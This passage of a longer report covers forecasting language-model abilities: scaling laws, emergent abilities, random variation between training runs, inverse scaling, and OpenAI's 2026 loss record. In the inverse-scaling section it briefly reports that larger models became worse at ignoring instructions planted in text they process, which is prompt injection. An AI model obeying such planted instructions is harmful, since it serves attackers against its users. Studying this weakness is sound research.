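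The relationship between loss and task scores also depends on the text used to measure the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection of text. For a given loss, the RedPajama models appeared to be better at answering questions about a document when they measured loss on C4, but the C4 models appeared to be better when they measured it on computer code.

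### GPT-4 and the programming problems

The best-known forecast of an ability is from 2023 and concerns GPT-4. Besides predicting the model's loss, OpenAI predicted its pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A program passes if it gives the right results when run. OpenAI based the pass-rate predictions on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered them before GPT-4's training finished.

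OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It charts the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

The prediction succeeded across the gap in scale that matters here, but the choice of problems made it easier. The method needs problems that every model used in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts. It therefore can't predict performance on problems that small models never solve, which is where a new ability would appear.

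OpenAI was also predicting the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is not the same as the share of problems solved. Suppose one model always solves a first problem and solves a second 1% of the time, while another solves each of them 10% of the time. Both have the same average logarithm, but the first model's average pass rate is 50.5% and the second's is 10%. Grouping the problems by difficulty keeps such gaps smaller, because the problems in a group have similar pass rates. GPT-4 scored 67% on the whole of HumanEval, against 48% for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI gives no forecast for that overall score.

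OpenAI warned that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse at it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### The optimistic and the pessimistic studies

Much of the apparent disagreement among later studies comes from differences in what they predicted and how far ahead.

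People who doubt that loss predicts task scores usually cite Lourie and colleagues, who re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks to check whether accuracy was a straight-line function of a transformed loss. It was for only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) overstates Lourie and colleagues' finding when it cites it as showing that most such fits fail to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves through existing results, and did not use those curves to predict the scores of larger models. They also counted a task as irregular if its scores followed an S-curve, a shape that other forecasters would willingly fit.

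Some of the irregularity came from how researchers ran the tests. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used a different number of answer options and models with different designs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. So the 39% may not hold for other tasks and models, but it does show that a forecaster can't assume a smooth trend without checking for one.

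The optimistic case rests largely on work by Krajewski and colleagues, who ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the one-step formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

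Those results are good, but they extrapolate only a short distance. The team also controlled the data and the training recipe, and excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task.

A forecaster who does not control how the model is trained should expect larger errors. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fitted a one-step formula to versions of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which took about five times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model, the predictions were off by at most 3.1 percentage points on three kinds of task. The errors were often larger for Google's Gemma 2 models. On common-sense questions, the predictions were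 off by 10 points for the largest Gemma and 26 for the smallest, even though the smallest had used less compute than either Llama model in the fit.

Predicting the rest of a training run that has already started is easier because the recipe is fixed. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on the histories of other models' training runs. It takes a model's test scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual words, and predicts the scores for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-curve given the true losses. About nine tenths of the improvement came from using a flexible network and the earlier scores. The rest came from the word probabilities, which can't be recovered from an average loss.

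The network also worked on models more than ten times larger than any it was trained on. But it needed data from the first fifth of each model's own training run, so it never predicted across more than a fivefold increase in compute. A developer could use it to stop an unpromising run early, but not to decide whether to start one.

A forecast based on loss can fit early results well and still be wrong about later ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* makes a longer forecast of the same type, using the first 80,000 steps of training to predict accuracy after 1.4 million, about 18 times as many. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description, a curve based on loss fitted the early results closely but overestimated later accuracy by about 9 percentage points. A forecast using a measure based on expert solutions to the task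 was off by only 0.3 points.

For tasks where the model writes out an answer, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence of how far ahead scores can be predicted. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tried to predict the largest model's success rate on mathematics problems from the results of smaller and smaller models. On GSM8K, predictions from compute were reliable only when the largest model in the fit was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. At that point the error levelled off at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the success rate. For a true rate of 20%, this would mean predicting between 17% and 23%.

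They also tried predicting success from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. On GSM8K, the constants in this formula barely changed even when the largest model used to fit them had a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. That is encouraging, but the overall prediction error was no better, and on a harder set of problems the constants were stable over a much shorter range. A forecaster would still have to predict the probability itself for a model that does not exist yet. They tested only the Pythia family of models.

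Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good later training. They collected results for about 7,000 models and, for each of six benchmarks, fitted an S-curve that 98% of the models should fall below. The curves still held for models released in the following months on four of the benchmarks, where the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

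This forecast extends across time but hardly across scale, because the main test compared old and new models only where their compute overlapped, to avoid extrapolation. The curve also kept moving on hard mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score within reach of a 13-billion-parameter model on these problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period their data covers, while on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. An early prediction of the mathematics score from size alone would have been far too low by the end, even for a model of the same size.

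### Across a thousandfold increase

The longest forecast with a published error is also one of the newest, and comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws*. The paper deals with tests on which small models score close to zero, so their scores give no basis for fitting an ordinary curve. It gradually makes these tests easier. In the version that worked best for long-range forecasts, a second, stronger model that can see the worked solution influences the choice of each word, and the researchers can adjust how strongly.

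They found that more help acts much like more compute. Accuracy follows a single S-curve in the sum

b₁ × log(compute) + b₂ × (amount of help) + b₃

with a floor and a ceiling that they also fit. Small models with a lot of help therefore trace out the steep part of the curve, which they could never reach unaided. To predict a large model's score on the original test, the researchers put in its compute and set the help to zero.

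They tested this on the GSM8K scores of Marin's Delphi models. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the 25.9% score of the model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same smaller models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models with up to a tenth of the target's compute still left it 12 points too low.

The method was less accurate, though, when the team used only one training run at most sizes instead of averaging over several. The average error across their forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, which is large relative to a score of 25.9%. Two simpler kinds of hint, which show the model part of the solution, gave substantial errors beyond a tenfold increase when used separately. The largest Delphi model already existed, so the team tested the method on a known result rather than making a prediction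 in advance.

The distances and errors can now be put side by side:

| Forecast | Increase in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, rest of a training run | up to 5 times | 2.0 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |
| Montgomery and colleagues, larger models from three kinds of task | up to 13 times | 0.2 to 10 points |
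| Schaeffer and colleagues, school mathematics | about 100 times | about 10% of the negative log success rate |
| OpenAI, selected programming problems | 1,000 times | small, but without a published figure |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues, school mathematics | 1,000 times | 3 points with hints, 13 without |

The formulas use the logarithm of compute, so we can measure how far ahead a forecast reaches in orders of magnitude. The forecasts behind the most optimistic results covered a factor of 6.7, or 0.83 orders of magnitude. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, more than three and a half times as far. The limit in the Pythia experiments was about two. If that limit also held for today's largest models, a developer would have to build a model ten times larger than them before predicting the scores of one a thousand times larger.

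Useful tests are also harder to find when the forecast is for a much larger model. If today's models already do fairly well on a test, a model a thousand times larger may score close to 100%, and even a correct forecast of that score could tell us little. Tests that today's models fail almost completely are more informative, but they provide almost no data for fitting an ordinary curve, and hints work only if someone has already written the test and has correct solutions to it.

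## Do new abilities appear without warning as models grow?

On some tests, models of many sizes score no better than guessing, and then a larger model does much better. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent, and since 2022 they have argued about how sudden they are. Much of the suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides smaller models' progress. But some abilities appear abruptly even on finer measures, and whether a model of a given size acquires them can depend partly on chance.

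### "More is different"

The idea comes from physics. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but argued that knowing those laws isn't enough to work out how large collections of particles behave. "Psychology is not applied biology," Anderson wrote, and biology is not applied chemistry. A crystal is a simple example. The laws of physics treat every point in space alike, yet the atoms of a crystal settle at particular, evenly spaced points, a pattern that a single atom doesn't have.

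In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's idea to AI. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapts its general definition from his, describing emergence as a change in the kind of behaviour brought about by a change in quantity. The change can be sharp, as when a nuclear chain reaction starts once enough uranium is packed together, or gradual, as when people moved from farming into other trades as populations grew.

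A change that fits this definition can still be predictable. Physicists know the temperature at which water freezes, even though a single molecule can't freeze. But people learned that temperature by observing water freeze, and nobody has yet observed a model a thousand times larger than today's.

The word "emergent" has other meanings too. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that almost everything a neural network can do is emergent in a broad sense, because developers design only its basic structure and the training procedure. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, use a stricter meaning from complexity science, where a system has an emergent property if a simple description with a few variables can replace the detailed account of its parts. A jump in a test score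 alone would not show this. The forecasting debate is about the narrower question of whether abilities arrive suddenly and unpredictably as models grow.

### Two abilities and when they appeared

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As they note, this means nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores, but it might still have been predictable from something else about those models.

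One of their examples is the jump in arithmetic that Ganguli and colleagues had also described, measured this time on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. In the GPT-3 family, the jump came at 13 billion parameters and 2 × 10²² operations. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, it came at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations, about five times as much compute.

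Another example is Word in Context, a test in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat guessing at any size, up to about 5 × 10²³ training operations. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed because it reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design. Its 62-billion-parameter version also failed, but its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, did clearly better than guessing. The larger version used eight times GPT-3's compute, so scaling up the existing design would have been a better suggestion than changing it.

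Wei and colleagues list about two dozen emergent abilities, some of which are techniques that help only large models. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering mathematics problems worked better than asking for the answer directly only when the model was trained with about 10²³ operations or more. The abilities appeared at very different scales. Adding eight-digit numbers with written intermediate steps took a model with only 40 million parameters, while Word in Context took about 28,000 times as much compute. On dozens of other BIG-Bench tasks, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance.

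Better data or training can lower these scales, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, though it was trained with less compute.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023 the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models improve smoothly and that the scoring creates the jumps.

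Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, that a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and that one mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

A model that gets half the steps right will most likely score zero on a test of a hundred such problems, just like a model that gets none right. Going from 50% to 80% per step is the largest improvement in the table, but it raises the final score by only 11 points, while going from 90% to 95% raises it by 25. Someone who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared without warning.

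Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking four models of the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they marked each answer as right or wrong, accuracy on the longer answers stayed near zero and then jumped as the models grew. They then counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or remove to correct each answer, and on this measure the same answers improved steadily with model size. When they asked many more questions, they found that even the small models were sometimes completely right. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

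They found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench, where more than 92% of the emergent abilities people had identified appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer exactly matches the correct text, and the other marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong. When they rescored LaMDA's emergent multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the error in the model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps deliberately by changing the scoring rule. Small image-processing networks improved smoothly at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

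The arithmetic result is persuasive because the answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. But none of the four models had between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, which leaves a 26-fold gap in size where the scores rose most. The 92% figure is harder to interpret because those two rules are also very common ways to score a test. A better argument from BIG-Bench is that, among some 88,000 combinations of task, scoring rule and model family, a few would probably show a jump by chance.

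Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that others might be real.

### Would a finer measure have given a warning?

For many purposes, the last column of the table is the one that matters. A program with one wrong line, for example, may not run at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that decisions by companies and governments often depend on whether a model can do the whole task. If raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% nearly doubles the number of finished tasks, that change is real for the people affected by it.

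But a forecaster who knew that accuracy per step was 80%, and had good reason to expect 95% from the next model, could still have predicted a score of 60%. So accuracy per step can be very useful for forecasting, even if nobody cares about single steps for their own sake.

A forecaster must already have the right task in mind and know how to give partial credit for it. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection about scoring and looked at the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. The loss improved with scale even among small models whose scores were still flat, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But Wei and colleagues could not predict from the loss at what scale the scores would start to rise.

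### How sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

The formula behind the ten-step example assumes that a model's error on each token of the answer falls smoothly as the model grows. Schaeffer and colleagues justify this assumption with scaling laws. But scaling laws describe the average loss over all kinds of text, which can fall smoothly even if progress on some tasks is uneven.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) show how this could work. They suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help predict far more of the text than others, and models learn the most useful ones first as they grow.

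Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that the skill ranked k is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k². A model with the ten most frequently needed skills would lack the skill required for 5.8% of tokens. With the top hundred skills the share would be 0.6%, and with the top thousand 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the error about tenfold, which is a power law. But the hundredth skill matters for only 0.006% of tokens, so learning it leaves no visible bump in the error curve.

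More generally, if the frequency is proportional to 1/kᵃ⁺¹, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to 1/nᵃ, where n is the number of skills learned. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, N. This gives the model-size term in the Chinchilla formula, A/Nᵃ.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem of this kind with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of a hundred zeros and ones was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following a power law. As the networks grew, the overall loss fell smoothly, but they solved each subtask only above a certain size. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency.

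The pattern is less clear in language. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for models of the Pythia family. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most predictions draw on many skills at once, and call such predictions polygenic, the genetics term for a trait that depends on many genes. They caution that some of the sudden drops may be noise, because they had only one model of each size.

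The researchers tested the theory roughly by sorting 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, such as continuing a numbered list. The theory predicted that group sizes would fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with quite different ones. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps.

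Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. Even if the theory doesn't hold for all of language, their artificial problem shows that a smooth loss curve is no evidence against sudden abilities. The theory also suggests that if someone could estimate how often a skill helps to predict the training text, they could forecast when a model would learn it. So far nobody has listed the skills, let alone estimated how often each one helps.

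### Thresholds that finer measures did not remove

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still summarises the dispute as one between Wei, who reported that abilities appear in sudden jumps, and Schaeffer, who argued that improvement looks smooth when measured differently. Several experiments since 2023 suggest that neither account covers every case.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared each model's scores on twelve benchmarks with its loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or large and trained on less.

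On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU and a similar exam in Chinese, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, all models scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. The shared threshold is surprising because the tests are so different. Du and colleagues think the four tests are simply harder than the others.

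Du and colleagues then checked the two exams with finer measures. The probability that the models gave to the right answer stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as it had for LaMDA, but they explain why this can be misleading. On a question with four options, a model that always gives 25% to each gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that always gives 70% to the first option and 10% to each of the others averages 1.02. A model can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by spreading its probabilities more evenly, without getting better at identifying the right answer. In their data, the Brier score reached 0.75 before the threshold and fell below 0.75 only afterwards. This weakens one part of the case against emergent abilities, although it doesn't affect the arithmetic results.

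Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve followed by gradual improvement, which is less dramatic than a jump. Because loss is predictable, a developer who knew the threshold for an ability could estimate how large a model must be to reach it. But Du and colleagues found their thresholds by training models that crossed them. Their loss threshold of 2.2 also applies only to their own mixture of text, since losses on different text are not comparable.

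### The same model trained twice

Before training, a program fills the network with random numbers, and the training text usually comes in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Developers almost always train a large model with only one seed, so they don't see how it would have turned out with another.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually.

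Random variation between training runs can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose a successful network scores 90% and a failed one scores zero, and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% at four increasing sizes. The average score rises steadily from 9% to 63%. But a researcher who trains one network of each size may well see scores of 0, 0, 90 and 90, and conclude that the ability requires a network of the third size. With other random seeds, the jump would come earlier or later. Zhao and colleagues found some seeds for which scores rose smoothly with size and others for which they jumped.

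They also replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously, and the networks still fell into two groups. So in these networks the difference between having the ability and lacking it was real, and the chance of acquiring it changed smoothly. The first successes, however, appeared abruptly. No network succeeded below a certain size, but a successful group appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, while most networks of that size still failed. (An attention head is the part of a network that selects which earlier tokens to use.)

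Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset their last layers to random values and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some copies of the model with half a billion parameters scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All copies of the model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around that level or higher. Much of the difference lay in whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability. The larger model also went through its training text five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not be the only cause. The copies did not split into high and low groups on ordinary training loss.

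In a newer study, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside ordinary language models for the cause. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, but all those with 160 million parameters or more did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed. When a model learned the task, its probability of giving the right answer rose sharply between two saved copies, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000.

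At that moment, several attention heads had switched from attending to all earlier tokens about equally to attending to the relevant ones. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns of 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump, and that version gained most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the network itself changed suddenly and that the jump did not come from the scoring. But the tasks were very simple, and the models were thousands of times smaller than leading ones.

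If large models behave in the same way, even a perfect forecast of some abilities could only give a probability. The results also suggest that training many small models would be an inexpensive way to get an early warning. If 5% of small models acquire an ability, a developer who trains one will probably miss it, but a developer who trains a hundred will almost certainly see it.

### Abilities that get worse before they get better

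Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones, and the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected tasks where this happens. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of eleven prize tasks, scores fell as models grew and then rose again in sufficiently large models. A forecast that extended the decline would have wrongly predicted that scores would keep falling. Adding one worked example to the prompt made every falling curve U-shaped or flat, so the trend also depended on how the models were prompted.

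One explanation is that the task contains an easier task that looks similar. In Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend, a small model might answer roughly at random. A medium-sized one might notice whether the person won and answer based on that, which is wrong whenever a good bet loses. A still larger one could work out the odds. If so, the medium-sized model is more capable than the small one, even though it scores lower. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) finds that tasks with such a distraction fit the U-shape, but leaves open whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the earlier models.

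Zhao and colleagues found another possible cause. On a counting task, average accuracy fell as networks grew over part of the size range, because fewer of them succeeded. Among those that did succeed, larger networks still did better.

An improving trend can also reverse as models grow. In one prize task, models had to process text containing an instruction they should not follow, a technique called prompt injection that attackers use against AI systems. Models first got better at ignoring the instruction as they grew, and then got worse. *Inverse Scaling* predicts that this weakness will keep growing with scale, presumably because larger models are better at following instructions of any kind.

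### Predicting an ability from models that lack it

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when larger models would start to succeed at a task, using only smaller models that scored at chance on it.

Their method relies on finetuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. A finetuned model starts to do better than chance at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, so the ability shows up in weaker models. The more examples they used for finetuning, the earlier it showed up. Snell and colleagues finetuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples and found the loss at which each group began to improve. They fitted the formula

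E = k × log(D)ᵃ + C

where E is that loss, D is the number of examples, and k, a and C are constants. To predict when an ordinary model would acquire the ability, they set D to the handful of examples in a normal prompt.

They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the most advanced of the small models to see how far ahead the method could reach:

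| Task | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Even the best of these is only 0.63 orders of magnitude, about a fifth of the three orders of magnitude in a thousandfold increase. The standard for success was also lenient. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 13 billion parameters has a loss only about 0.1 lower than one with 3 billion trained on the same text, so a forecast could be off by most of that difference and still count as a success. Many of the actual errors were much smaller.

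Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold forecast for GPT-4, although OpenAI's forecast covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve. Van Adrichem and colleagues have since used their hints to forecast across a thousandfold gap on GSM8K.

Snell and colleagues also made one prediction about an ability that none of Meta's Llama 2 models had. Even with 70 billion parameters, these models solved at most 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept using the same kind of training data. No Llama 2 model of that size existed to test the prediction. They expect the method to work less well for AI agents, whose tasks combine many different skills, because finetuning on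 a limited number of examples often fails to improve a model's abilities broadly.

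## What do the loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic show about which abilities arrive when?

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published records of how their models' pretraining loss had changed over time. The loss fell at both companies, and from early 2026 OpenAI's fell about seven times faster than before. OpenAI's chart places several abilities at particular levels of loss, but OpenAI determined these levels from models it had already trained. One of the largest gains in ability came when models learned to reason at length before answering, and that gain barely shows in the loss.

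### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques only use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore thinks the best way to follow progress is to track how well models predict. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, but researchers can measure the loss of weak and strong models on the same text.

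OpenAI used a sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of the training data. It measured each model's log-perplexity after pretraining, without the effect of later stages such as reinforcement learning. The chart covers 13 released models and one internal one, and 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the values:

| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | Ability marked on the chart |
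|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Does better if it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
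| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 | |

These small differences in loss compound over a passage. The loss fell by 0.025 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which makes a typical 100-token stretch of the code about 12 times as probable under the newer model. It fell by 0.127 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes the same stretch more than 300,000 times as probable.

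GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models OpenAI released just before and after it because OpenAI made it larger. OpenAI did not release a model with a lower loss until a year later.

### Were the abilities predicted?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded to the chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on its vertical axis (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). His claim is hard to check because OpenAI's employees may have made private guesses. But the chart is not evidence against it, because the labels describe what models were found to do after they were trained.

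A forecaster with this chart in December 2025 would have seen eight models and two labels, one for fluent conversation and one for doing better with time to think. The forecaster could have extended the line to estimate when the loss would reach 0.83, but would have found no sign on the chart that a model with that loss would be an expert in cybersecurity.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates on selected programming problems in 2023, but it had an existing test and smaller models that could sometimes pass it. Predicting the loss at which an unfamiliar ability will appear would be much harder.

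The ability labels on OpenAI's chart are also imprecise. Wei and colleagues had found that writing out reasoning helped models trained with about 10²³ operations, less than GPT-3 used, so this ability did not begin with GPT-4. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, and the chart marks a useful programmer a year later at 0.871. A drop of 0.005 is unlikely to turn a model into a useful programmer. Later training, which the chart leaves out, probably accounts for much of the difference in ability.

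The mathematics label has better support. In one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, models attempt unsolved mathematical problems, and Pachocki reports that breakthroughs started coming one after another when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. The task stayed the same while the model changed, which suggests a real threshold. But OpenAI found the threshold by running the model. Reaching that loss was also not enough on its own. OpenAI used about 10,000 copies of an AI agent working together to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

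Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He says that nobody knows what they will be and that OpenAI may not even be testing for them today. He also thinks that AI could conceivably produce a run of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent run in mathematics, as early as 2027.

The forecast window is 0.06 to 0.08 below GPT-6.2 Astra's loss. The labels already on the chart are 0.04 to 0.07 apart, so another notable ability by then would continue the pattern. That makes the forecast plausible, but also hard to get wrong, because someone who looks back over a large improvement will nearly always find a new ability to label. A forecast that named an ability beforehand, with a test for it, would be much stronger evidence that loss can be used to predict new abilities.

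### Why did the loss start falling faster?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

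A forecaster who extended the older line from 0.871 in February 2026 would have predicted a loss of about 0.854 by November. The actual loss was 0.761, which would have taken five years to reach at the old pace. The choice of line matters just as much for Pachocki's window. The internal model's loss of 0.732 is 0.032 above the window's upper edge, a gap that would take two and a half months to close at the new pace and almost a year and a half at the old one.

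Scaling laws could still have held, because they relate loss to training compute for a given recipe, while OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. If OpenAI suddenly used far more compute or found a much better recipe, loss would fall faster over time even if the company had predicted every model's loss correctly. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) says he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI has not published that version, so outsiders can't separate the effect of more compute from that of a better recipe.

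One explanation for the faster fall is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Pachocki credits the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and only partly to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account, according to 日本時事新聞. People had come up with all the ideas in GPT-6 Astra that the pretraining staff considered important, but some staff developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and some said it had supplied a key insight.

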